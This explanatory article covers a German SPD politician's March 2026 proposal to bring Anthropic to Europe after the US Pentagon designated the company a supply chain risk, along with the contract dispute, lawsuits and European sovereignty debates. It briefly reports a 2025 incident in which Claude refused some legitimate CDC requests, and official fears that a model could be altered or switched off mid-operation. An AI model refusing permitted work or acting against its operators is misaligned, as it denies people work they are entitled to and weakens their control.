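# The SPD proposal to bring Anthropic to Europe after its exclusion by the US government

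## Anthropic, the SPD and digital sovereignty before the dispute

In March 2026, Matthias Mieves, a member of the German parliament for the centre-left Social Democrats (SPD), proposed that Germany and the European Union offer the American artificial intelligence (AI) company Anthropic a new base in Europe. The US government had just ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and was excluding it from military supply chains, because the company would not lift two restrictions on how the armed forces could use its models. Mieves saw a "once-in-a-lifetime chance" and wrote to the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and to Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Anthropic already had offices in Europe and had raised $30 billion from investors only weeks earlier.

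### Anthropic and its investors

Former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in San Francisco in 2021. Its law firm, Orrick, calls it an AI "safety and research company" in *Anthropic Raises $30B Series G at $380B Post-Money Valuation* (2026), a description Anthropic has long used for itself. Anthropic sells Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and can then write, answer questions and produce computer code. Claude is among the frontier models, the most capable general AI models available at a given time. Customers use it as a chat assistant, build it into their own software, or work with Claude Code, a tool that writes and changes programs on a developer's instructions.

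Business customers and software developers drove the company's growth. When it announced its latest funding round on 12 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) put its run-rate revenue at $14 billion. A run rate projects the current pace of sales over a full year, so this is more than the company had earned in any actual year. Claude Code accounted for over $2.5 billion of it, more than double the figure at the start of January. More than 500 customers were spending at a rate above $1 million a year, up from a dozen two years earlier.

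The valuation of $380 billion, which nearly every report on the German proposal repeated, comes from the same announcement. The funding round, a Series G, raised $30 billion. The valuation is "post-money", which means it includes the new cash. Investors therefore bought a little under 8 percent of the company, and the valuation applies the price they paid to the whole company. Investors had valued Anthropic at $183 billion in the previous round, according to Ropek (2026), in *Anthropic raises another $30 billion in series G*, so the valuation had more than doubled in about five months.

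GIC, a sovereign wealth fund of Singapore, and Coatue, an American investment firm, led the round. GIC had already made a "significant investment" in the $13 billion Series F (GIC, 2026). Other state money came from MGX of Abu Dhabi, the Qatar Investment Authority and Temasek, Singapore's other state investor. Most of the remaining investors named are American, including BlackRock, Fidelity, JPMorganChase and Sequoia Capital. Few were European. The Edinburgh asset manager Baillie Gifford took part, but Anthropic's list of significant investors includes no fund belonging to an EU government. Several foreign states had invested in the company before any European politician suggested doing so.

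A second group of shareholders mattered more to a possible move. Daniel Abbou, who heads an association of German AI companies, named Amazon and Google as Anthropic's main investors in the German broadcaster DW's article *AI* (2026). Both had invested before the Series G, a round that did include part of the money Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia had already promised. All four are also suppliers. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and sells it through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic thus relied on some of its American shareholders for compute, the specialised chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models.

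### The company in Europe

On 7 November 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced that it would open offices in Paris and Munich. It already had offices in London, Dublin and Zurich, of which only Dublin is in the EU. Within a year, Anthropic had tripled its staff in its Europe, Middle East and Africa region, run-rate revenue there had grown more than ninefold, faster than in any other region, and the number of customers worth over $100,000 a year had grown more than tenfold. Anthropic gave no absolute figures for staff, revenue or customer numbers, so it is unclear how much of its income came from Europe.

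Anthropic's customers in Germany included BMW, the software company SAP and the online bank N26. In France, they included L'Oréal, the drugmaker Sanofi and Doctolib, a service for booking medical appointments. According to Anthropic, these companies used Claude to write new programs, improve existing software and fix network faults. Both countries ranked among the top 20 in Claude usage per person.

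Anthropic described the two new offices as regional hubs for sales, partnerships and work with policymakers, and said that its European staff as a whole would range from research and engineering to sales. The manager for southern Europe, the Middle East and Africa, recruited from Google Cloud, was to be based in Paris. The company had not yet announced a head for the region that includes Germany, Austria, Switzerland and Poland. In Munich it began by supporting two hackathons (programming contests) run by a student initiative at the city's Technical University. All this was on the scale of a foreign branch, far smaller than a headquarters. When Mieves later suggested Berlin, Paris or Munich as a possible base, Anthropic had already chosen Paris and Munich for its new offices.

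Bavaria's government celebrated the Munich office. In *Nächster Digital-Coup in Bayern* (2025) ("Next digital coup in Bavaria"), a press release from the Bavarian digital ministry the same day, minister Fabian Mehring counted Anthropic as the latest in a series of arrivals that included OpenAI, Apple, Google and Microsoft. He credited the state's €5.5 billion technology programme and a venture capital fund for start-ups. He also said Bavaria did not want to stand on the sidelines while companies from Asia and the United States divided the wealth of the future among themselves. His solution was to bring the American companies to Munich. That brings jobs and expertise, and perhaps tax revenue, but leaves decisions about the technology with the American companies.

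### Mieves and the governing coalition

Since May 2025, Germany had had a coalition government led by Merz's Christian Democrats (CDU) and their Bavarian sister party, the CSU, with the SPD as junior partner. The CDU and CSU together held 208 of the 630 seats in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, and the SPD held 120. The SPD had the finance ministry, but the CDU had digital policy, under the minister Karsten Wildberger. *Ein Digitalminister auf Mission* ("A digital minister on a mission"; Menhard, 2026) covers his enthusiasm for AI. Von der Leyen is also a Christian Democrat, so Mieves was writing to two people from the other party in the coalition, neither of whom was obliged to do more than reply.

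DW introduced him as the SPD's digital policy spokesperson. In the Bundestag, each party's members form a parliamentary group, divide subjects among working groups that mirror the committees, and elect the spokespersons. A spokesperson speaks for the parliamentary group on a subject, a role separate from government office. The SPD parliamentary group's *Nachwahl Arbeitsgruppen* (2018) records one vote to replace the spokespersons for foreign affairs and for culture after they became ministers of state at the Foreign Office.

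A spokesperson also ranks below the deputy chair who covers the same subject. The SPD parliamentary group's *Wahl des Geschäftsführenden Vorstandes* (2025), the announcement of its leadership elections, lists Armand Zorn as the deputy chair for digital affairs, the economy, energy and transport. A spokesperson prepares the group's line, argues it in committee and in the press, and negotiates with the CDU/CSU counterpart. The written result is usually a position paper. The SPD parliamentary group's *Ein bundesweites digitales Bürgerkonto* (2026), for example, sets out the digital working group's July 2026 proposal for a single online account for all public services. Part of that plan would require a constitutional amendment, for which the SPD would need two-thirds majorities in both chambers.

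Such papers can have influence when they add to other pressure. In 2026 the coalition's leaders planned to cut back the public's right to government information, and the SPD's members of parliament opposed the plan in a paper of their own. Reuter (2026), in *SPD-Fraktion gegen De-facto-Abschaffung der Informationsfreiheit*, described the plan as increasingly shaky by then, with much of civil society and the responsible authorities already opposed. But a spokesperson's letter to the chancellor is only a suggestion, because a spokesperson cannot spend public money, negotiate with a company on Germany's behalf or commit the European Commission to anything.

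Mieves was 40 at the time. He had studied business administration in Mannheim and worked for Deutsche Telekom from 2011 to 2021, in areas including innovation, marketing and smart-home products, according to Initiative Jugendparlament's profile *Matthias Mieves, MdB*. Voters in Kaiserslautern, in the south-west, elected him to the Bundestag in 2021 and again in 2025. There he specialised in the digitisation of the health system. During the 2025 coalition talks, the SPD put him on its negotiating team for health, while Zorn led the team for digital policy.

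His exact title is less certain than the coverage suggests, though it would have made little difference to his powers. In May 2026, osna.fm's *SPD Demands Trillion-Euro Private Capital* called both him and a party colleague, Johannes Schätzl, "digital policy experts", without calling either a spokesperson.

### Two meanings of digital sovereignty

Mieves presented his idea as a step towards digital sovereignty, a phrase that German and EU politicians often use and seldom define. *Digitale Souveränität* (Görnemann, 2024), an introduction for the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, opens with the remark that the phrase sounds good and means a lot. Its most useful sense is the ability of a state or bloc to use and govern key digital technology without another state being able to cut off its access. Beyond that, supporters of digital sovereignty can have quite different aims.

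One school of thought wants European ownership and control. Katharina Dröge, a leader of the Greens in the Bundestag, argued in a May 2026 paper that for security-sensitive work, and for software, cloud services and payments, European authorities should use only products beyond the control and reach of non-European governments (Dröge, 2026). She wrote that the federal administration spent almost half a billion euros on Microsoft licences in 2025, and that this money could have gone to European and open-source suppliers. Three German officials, from the central bank, the federal cybersecurity agency and the state government of Hesse, take a broader view in *Impuls zur Stärkung digitaler Souveränität in Deutschland und Europa* (Köhler-Geib, Plattner and Sinemus, 2026). For them, sovereignty includes the ability to develop key technologies oneself as well as to use them.

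The other school mainly wants guaranteed access. Von der Leyen took this position at the G7 summit in June 2026, after Washington had forced Anthropic to withhold its newest models from foreigners. *EU chief says Europe, US need to be strong partners in AI*, in Hürriyet Daily News, quotes her as saying it was in both sides' interest that "our citizens and companies can safely use the best AI models". She was asking for a dependable partnership in which the models could remain American.

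A German hospital that uses a European company's model satisfies the first school, even if the model is mediocre. If it uses the best American model under an agreement that prevents the US government from cutting off access, it satisfies the second, though its fees go to California. Much of the appeal of moving Anthropic to Europe lay in the prospect of satisfying both schools with a leading model from a European company. The Munich office satisfied neither, because Anthropic remained an American company subject to US government orders.

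### Mistral and the AI Act

Three former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. The company trains general-purpose language models and sells them to companies and governments. Among companies based in the EU, it was arguably the only one still trying to compete with the American laboratories across the whole range of general-purpose models. DW called it the only European company currently able to build large language models, which is not literally true. Aleph Alpha of Heidelberg had trained and released two families of these models, Luminous and Pharia, and in September 2025 Swiss public research institutions published a large open model called Apertus.

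It did so with far less money. Investors led by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-production machines, valued Mistral at €11.7 billion in September 2025. Anthropic's $380 billion valuation, which DW converted to €327 billion, was about 28 times as high. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, belongs to the first school on sovereignty. "So we don't want our industry to be running on American AI," he told German radio in March 2026, in remarks quoted by DW. In his view, Europe had to be able to create the models and operate the data centres they run in. Mensch has a commercial interest in this position, since Mistral sells an alternative to American AI and Anthropic would have been a formidable competitor with a seat in Munich.

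Any AI company that sells in the EU, wherever it is based, must also comply with the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable, and bans those with unacceptable risk. It places separate duties on the makers of general-purpose models such as Claude, and exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. The EU's Apply AI Strategy, set out in the European Commission's *Strategie „KI anwenden“* (2025), is a later policy paper on spreading the use of AI. It dates from October 2025 and has no legal force, although DW described the Act as part of it.

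## How the US government excluded Anthropic, December 2025 to March 2026

Until early 2026 Anthropic was one of the US government's most trusted AI suppliers. The fullest account of how that changed is in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued in August in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits against the government. Judge Rita Lin decided mostly in Anthropic's favour and sharply criticised the officials involved, but her account of events draws on emails, sworn statements and the government's own files, and neither side disputed most of it.

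### Claude in the US government

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, at first through contractors that built it into their products. In March 2025 the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. A Pentagon agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). At that ceiling, Anthropic's agreement would average $100 million a year, less than 1 percent of its annualised revenue in February 2026.

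Military customers had looser rules than the public. By January 2026, for example, they could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. But Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human oversight. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these two restrictions.

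### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The dispute began in talks in autumn 2025 about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop its usage rules and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". They later extended the demand to every existing and future deployment. Anthropic gave up most of its rules but kept the two restrictions. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made the demand general policy, ordering officials to put "any lawful use" wording into all AI contracts within 180 days. After that, any concession to Anthropic would have been an exception to his order.

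Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. Amodei argued mainly from Claude's limitations. He said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. In surveillance, he said, it might gather more information about Americans than its user intended, and existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with such data. On 15 January he wrote that his proposals came from knowledge of how the models behave and were "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its principle of all lawful uses.

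Anthropic's offer of flexibility made things worse. According to Michael, the company's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon could ask for an exception to a restriction but would have to call Anthropic in real time to get it. Michael later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond the restrictions themselves, but an official planning for war could understandably object to having to call a supplier.

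The argument was also becoming public by then. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and in February he discussed the subject with the *New York Times*. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". In mid-February a Pentagon source told the news site Axios that the department would make Anthropic "pay a price", a remark Anthropic later quoted in its complaint.

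### The ultimatum and the refusal

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday, 27 February, to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would cut it off from the Pentagon and other agencies and issue a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

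Amodei replied two days later in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the two threats were "inherently contradictory", since one implied that Anthropic was a security risk and the other that Claude was essential to national security. The threats made sense as bargaining, because each gave Anthropic more to lose by refusing, but they are hard to reconcile as judgements about security. An official might want a product and still distrust its maker, but forcing the maker to keep supplying it would be an odd response to a fear of sabotage.

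Anthropic said in a statement, reported by Fortune (2026), that it was still willing to negotiate but that the Pentagon's latest contract wording had made "virtually no progress" on the two restrictions. Amodei wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" accept the demand. He noted that US agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Powerful AI could assemble these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, so a promise to stay within the law would have offered little protection.

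Amodei was less categorical about weapons. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to control them. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make these systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. Amodei also supported lawful foreign intelligence work, and the surveillance restriction protected only Americans, so Europeans would not have benefited from it directly.

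### The measures of 27 February to 5 March

The government acted in several steps over seven days. They differed a good deal in legal force and reach.

| Date (2026) | Measure | Author | Legal basis cited | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Order on Truth Social | President Trump | None | All federal agencies must stop using Anthropic's technology; the Pentagon and similar users get six months |
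| 27 February | Order on X | Hegseth | None | The Pentagon must designate Anthropic; military contractors, suppliers and partners must end all commercial activity with it |
| 3 March | Formal determinations | Hegseth | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Pentagon purchases under each statute, including subcontracts |
| 4 March | Notices to Anthropic | Hegseth | The same two statutes | Inform the company that the determinations apply immediately |
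| 5 March | Removal memorandum | The Pentagon's chief information officer | The designation | All Pentagon systems and networks, within 180 days; all contracts with defence companies |

Trump posted his order at 3:47 p.m. Washington time, more than an hour before the deadline, telling agencies to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". He also threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not cooperate during the phase-out. The same day, the General Services Administration, which arranges purchasing for much of the government, suspended access to Anthropic's models, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude. The Treasury followed on Monday. State Department staff received instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic and remove it as a subcontractor. The agency responsible for nuclear weapons told its teams to pause work that used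 Claude.

Hegseth went further in his post, declaring that, "effective immediately", no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Google had its own agreement with the Pentagon, and Amazon and Microsoft sell it cloud computing, so the ban, taken literally, would have forced all three to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic depended on such companies for compute, which made this potentially the most dangerous of the measures.

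It also had the weakest legal basis. When Anthropic sued, Fortune (2026) reported that most legal experts said the law on supply chain risks did not support such a ban. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute did. The formal notices were much narrower, but Hegseth never withdrew the post, so companies with military contracts had reason to worry about it.

Michael's four-page risk assessment, which justified the designation, is dated 2 March, the first working day after Hegseth announced the decision. Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March. Michael was still trying to reach a deal the next morning, when he emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Hegseth's letters arrived that evening. Six months later, Anthropic was still the only American company to have received the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's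 *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

### What the two statutes allow

In 2010, Congress passed the law that became 10 U.S.C. § 3252 because it was concerned that a globalised technology industry had left military systems open to attack. The law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system to spy on it or disrupt it. Such systems include those for intelligence, commanding forces and weapons. The law lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for these systems, whether it sells directly or through another contractor.

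Before excluding a company, the secretary must consult procurement officials and determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also explain the decision to congressional committees. Section 3252 does not let him exclude a company from other government departments or force contractors to end dealings with it that are unrelated to national security systems.

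The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 created 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which the Yale Journal on Regulation calls "rarely used". The provision applies to information technology purchases generally, not only to those for national security systems. According to Anthropic's *Petition for Review* (2026), Hegseth's notice under this law covered all of the company's products and services that met the statute's definitions, now or in the future. It also provided for excluding them from subcontracts. Hegseth used a shortened procedure that the law allows in urgent national security cases.

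The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviews decisions under § 4713, described the practical effects in its *Order* (2026) of 8 April. By then the Pentagon had cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, begun removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using the company on Pentagon work. Those contractors could still use Claude on work for anyone else.

### The reasons on each side

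The two sides fundamentally disagreed about who decides which uses of an AI model are safe, which is how the California court described the conflict in its March *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. Hegseth thought the president and the officials under him should decide, and wrote that Anthropic was trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. His argument is a serious one, because a supplier that forbids lawful uses places limits on the armed forces that no legislature has voted for, and soldiers may come to depend on its product before they encounter those limits.

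Anthropic accepted much of this. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Anthropic argued that it was only declining to sell Claude for two purposes for which it had never tested the model, and that the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else. Contracts normally work this way, but that freedom would have been of little help to the Pentagon if, as Anthropic said, it had no other frontier model on its classified systems.

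The Pentagon also claimed, on thin evidence, that Anthropic posed a security risk. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the Pentagon would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He cited the company's contract terms, its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and an incident in which its leadership had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The last claim rested on a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software supplier. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

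Government lawyers later also cited a 2025 incident in which the public version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem. At a March hearing, government lawyer Eric Hamilton said the fear was that Anthropic "will manipulate the software" if it disliked what the Pentagon was doing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*.

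In sworn statements that the government did not rebut, Anthropic's executives said the company cannot reach, alter or switch off a model once it is running on Pentagon systems. The government then stopped arguing that Anthropic might shut down a model in mid-operation and argued instead that it might tamper with a future version. That worry is more reasonable, because the Pentagon needs new versions of Claude and nobody can fully inspect the inner workings of a large language model. But the government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model, so it was the quarrel that set the company apart.

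Brianna Rosen of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government points out in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that the Pentagon could simply have ended the contract or invited new bids. She also describes the deal OpenAI reached with the Pentagon around the same time. OpenAI accepted the wording on lawful use but reportedly obtained limits on mass domestic surveillance and on directing fully autonomous weapons. Neither side had published the contract, so it is impossible to say how firm those limits were. If the reports are right, the Pentagon could accept something close to Anthropic's two restrictions, provided the supplier first agreed to the principle of all lawful uses.

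### What the exclusion left untouched

When DW reported Mieves's proposal on 12 March, it wrote that the US government had banished Anthropic from its "entire supply chain". This was nearly accurate for the Pentagon, once the six-month phase-out was over, but less accurate for civilian agencies. Trump had told those agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and some later removed it from their contractors' work too, but the formal designation did not apply to civilian agencies.

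In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), published on 5 March, Amodei wrote that the designation did not affect the "vast majority" of customers. It applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of a Pentagon contract. An aircraft maker could not use Claude on a fighter jet it was building for the air force, but could use it on an airliner. A bank or hospital with no federal work could carry on as before, and so could BMW and SAP in Germany. Anthropic could still operate in the United States, raise money there and sell abroad, and it still had its security clearances when it went to court.

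Anthropic had lost one large customer and others that followed the president's order. It also faced a threat to its ties with military contractors, though how much force that threat had was uncertain. The company still had its home market, although readers of DW's article could easily have thought otherwise, and it had less reason to leave the US than the word "banish" suggests.

### The lawsuits and the losses claimed

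Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California it challenged Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the designation under § 3252, naming the Pentagon and 17 other federal bodies as defendants. It argued that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for its opinions, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. It also argued that Hegseth had misused § 3252, since the company had no ties to any adversary of the United States. Challenges to decisions under § 4713 go straight to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic filed a separate petition there. In August the California court set aside the designation under § 3252 and Hegseth's ban, but in September the D.C. Circuit upheld the determination under § 4713.

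Anthropic wrote in its complaint that "hundreds of millions of dollars" were at risk in the near term. DW reported a figure of multiple billions that week. The figures differ largely because they rest on different assumptions. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the larger estimate assumed that every measure stood and Anthropic could do no business with federal agencies or defence contractors. In that case, the company expected to lose between 50 and 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its total revenue for 2026.

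More than a hundred business customers had already contacted Anthropic with questions and doubts. A partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year had switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency that the Pentagon's designation did not cover.

The D.C. Circuit was more sceptical about the total. In April its judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but found the amount "not fully clear". They cited Amodei's own assurance about the vast majority of customers, and signs that the refusal had made Claude more popular with the public. Anthropic had reason to emphasise its losses in court, because emergency relief requires showing serious harm, and to reassure customers it wanted to keep. A loss of $2 billion, at the low end of "multiple billions", would have been about a seventh of its February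 run rate.

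## The SPD letter of March 2026 and its three proposals

Mieves wrote to Merz and von der Leyen within two weeks of Trump's order of 27 February, urging them to offer to bring Anthropic to Europe, where it could develop its "human-centered, trustworthy AI". He also posted the letter on social media. DW, which interviewed him, reported the letter on 12 March but did not say when he had sent it.

DW called Mieves the SPD's digital policy spokesperson, but his parliamentary group used that title for Johannes Schätzl. It did so in a comment on new cybersecurity rules before DW's article, and again in June in *Kinder- und Jugendschutz in der digitalen Welt stärken* (2026), a press release on protecting children online. Mieves sat on the Bundestag's digital affairs committee, but the letter looks more like one member's initiative than a party position, and DW mentions no endorsement by the SPD's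 leaders.

### An idea already in circulation

*A Safe Harbour for Responsible AI* (2026), an unsigned manifesto, appeared online on 28 February, the day after Trump's order and before Mieves's proposal. It disclaimed any ties to Anthropic or political parties and called on the Commission and EU governments to invite the company publicly. Under its plan, Anthropic would keep its operations around the world, but a European entity would decide when to release new models. A committee within that entity could veto any use of them for mass surveillance or fully autonomous killing.

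*Anthropic is a better fit for Europe than for the US* (2026), a column on the Dutch technology site IO+, followed on 2 March. The columnist suggested that Anthropic relocate or concentrate on the European market, which would free it from the whims of American politics and give the EU direct access to the most advanced AI. The Dutch writer Rutger Bregman also said that Europe should welcome the company "with open arms".

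Around the same time, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, noted in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* that the idea was spreading on European social media and in "higher-level chatter". He thought an immediate move was impossible. Instead, he wanted allied democracies to persuade American developers, whether Anthropic or others, to gradually place more of their compute and business abroad.

Goutbeek (2026), of the European Policy Centre in Brussels, proposed another response that did not require Anthropic to move, in *The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for opposing killer robots. Europe must respond*. When buying AI, European governments would favour developers that verifiably respect international law. They would also spend defence money on testing military AI, especially in the American equipment they depend on. Governments could have started on both without Anthropic's consent.

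Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, wrote directly to Amodei in the first week of March. He praised the company's "steadfastness" and promised "a stable, proportionate and pro-innovation environment", according to City AM's *Sadiq Khan invites Anthropic to move to London*. Despite the headline, Khan asked for much less than Mieves did. He requested a meeting and offered to help Anthropic "expand operations further" in London, where it already had an office. His staff said there had been talks with "senior leaders" of the company that week, according to a BBC report carried by the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline.

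### A base in Berlin, Paris or Munich

Mieves wanted Merz and von der Leyen to offer Anthropic a major European city as a "potential new base", and suggested these three. A base could have meant moving Anthropic's legal seat and leadership, or building a second research centre while it remained an American company. Only moving the seat and leadership would have begun to take it out of the US government's reach, and that decision belonged to Anthropic's directors and shareholders.

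Merz could have invited Anthropic the same day, since an invitation requires no legal power. Making the invitation attractive would have been harder. He could have promised help with visas and sought federal research money, but German states and cities control most planning decisions, and changes to corporate tax have to pass parliament. A large subsidy would normally need the Commission's approval under EU state aid rules. Only the French government could have made a serious offer for Paris, and Mieves had not written to it.

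Von der Leyen could have spoken for the EU and perhaps made a subsidy easier to get. But she had no building land to offer, and member states issue work visas and set corporate tax rates. Within the Commission, Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president for technology, would probably have handled much of the work. An Austrian state secretary wrote to her in June to propose a similar idea, according to The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026).

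### An alliance of European investors

Mieves also wanted new European investors, including public ones, to secure "digital sovereignty". DW mentions pension funds and "Euro-bonds", debt that European states issue and guarantee jointly.

Merz could not order a pension fund to buy shares in Anthropic. Germany's state pension scheme pays pensioners mostly from current contributions and taxes and keeps only a small reserve. The managers of occupational funds must invest in the interest of their members. Leicht also saw pension and sovereign wealth funds as possible anchor investors, because they had missed much of the growth in technology, but he admitted the plan was risky. He doubted that the EU alone had enough capital and wanted Canada and Britain to take part.

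Joint bonds were even less feasible. Von der Leyen could have proposed them, but national governments would have had to agree, just as every member state had to ratify the EU's borrowing for its pandemic recovery fund. Merz's party has long opposed making joint debt permanent, and he would have had to abandon that position to help buy shares in an American company.

At the February valuation, a 10 percent stake would have cost $38 billion, or about €33 billion. This was more than Anthropic had raised in its Series G, and a few weeks after that round the company had little obvious need for more cash. A minority stake would also have given Europe little sovereignty. State investors from Singapore, Abu Dhabi and Qatar already owned shares, but as an American company Anthropic would still have to obey an order from Washington to cut off foreign customers.

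### A guarantee of future partnership

Merz could have delivered more of the last proposal, a guarantee by the Commission and leading European countries to work with Anthropic. DW does not say what form the partnership would take, but public contracts are the obvious one. Leicht also recommended them, writing that they tend to last and that governments "can decide to hand them out tomorrow".

EU procurement law generally requires public bodies to open large contracts to competition, so a promise to favour one American supplier would have given competitors such as Mistral good reason to complain. There are exceptions for sensitive defence and security work. Merz could have told his ministries to test Claude and to use those exceptions where they applied, and von der Leyen could have encouraged similar trials in the Commission's own offices, but neither could commit other European governments.

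Germany could easily have afforded a contract to replace Anthropic's Pentagon agreement, since its federal administration spent several times the agreement's value on Microsoft licences each year. The manifesto listed work for which Europe could buy AI immediately, including cyber defence, emergency planning, translation and the drafting of documents. None of this depended on where Anthropic had its headquarters. BMW and SAP were already customers while the company was based in San Francisco, and a German ministry could have become one too.

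### Whom Anthropic's restrictions protected

Mieves told DW that the refusal showed that "the protection of the individual plays a role for Anthropic", and that this "fits the legal situation in Europe". This claim of shared values is only partly true. He also thought Anthropic might move now that Washington had broken with it, so Europe should make an offer at once. Daniel Abbou of the German AI association, whom DW also interviewed, doubted that Anthropic could leave its American investors and cloud suppliers.

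Anthropic gave up a government contract and risked far more to keep its two restrictions, which is good evidence that it meant them. But the surveillance restriction protected only Americans. The Pentagon's terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records, certain kinds of intelligence collection. In principle, American analysts could have used Claude to search a German's intercepted emails without breaking Anthropic's rules.

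Europeans had reason to care that Amodei objected only to domestic surveillance. Ball (2026), in *Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute Reverberates in European Capitals*, recalls the documents that Edward Snowden leaked from the US National Security Agency in 2013. They revealed mass surveillance of allied countries and their leaders, with heavy involvement by American technology companies. The scandal strengthened European efforts to regulate those companies. Ball thinks European regulators will "almost certainly" have noticed the limits of Amodei's objection.

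In the February statement that DW quotes, Anthropic called mass surveillance of Americans "a violation of fundamental rights". Its restriction on fully autonomous weapons did not depend on anyone's nationality. But the company objected to these weapons because current models were not reliable enough, and better models could remove that objection.

The restriction also allowed much military work. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Europe's AI Blind Spot*, the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026 and the later strikes on Iran relied on Claude. The foundation, which is close to the German Greens, writes that Claude suggested target coordinates and helped set the order of strikes. DW, however, said it was unclear exactly how the military had used the model. Anthropic's terms allowed these uses if people still approved each strike.

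Two points support Mieves. Anthropic's rules were stricter for ordinary customers than for the Pentagon, so a German company or ministry that bought the commercial version would have had to accept more limits. Amodei's January essay, which the court quotes, also concerned AI abuses "within democracies". He was worried about what a government can do to its own people, which helps explain why he ruled out mass surveillance of Americans when his customer was the American military. The same principle would support a ban on mass surveillance of Germans by German agencies, but that would have been a new commitment, which Mieves could not infer from a dispute about Americans.

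### What European law requires

European law goes further than Anthropic did in limiting surveillance. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers foreigners as well as citizens. In 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the country's foreign intelligence service must respect the privacy of communications even when it monitors foreigners abroad. The service may still spy on them, but only within constitutional limits.

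Supporters of a move mostly pointed to the AI Act. IO+ wrote that it "fits seamlessly" with Anthropic's philosophy. *A Safe Harbour for Responsible AI* says the Act puts into law the principles for which Washington had penalised the company. The Act bans the untargeted collection of facial images for recognition databases and some systems that score citizens by their behaviour. But it exempts purely military and national security systems, and this exemption covered the uses in dispute in Washington. IO+ overlooked this when it named defence as a field in which the EU demands strict human oversight. If a European army had asked Anthropic to drop its two restrictions, the company could not have relied on the AI Act to refuse.

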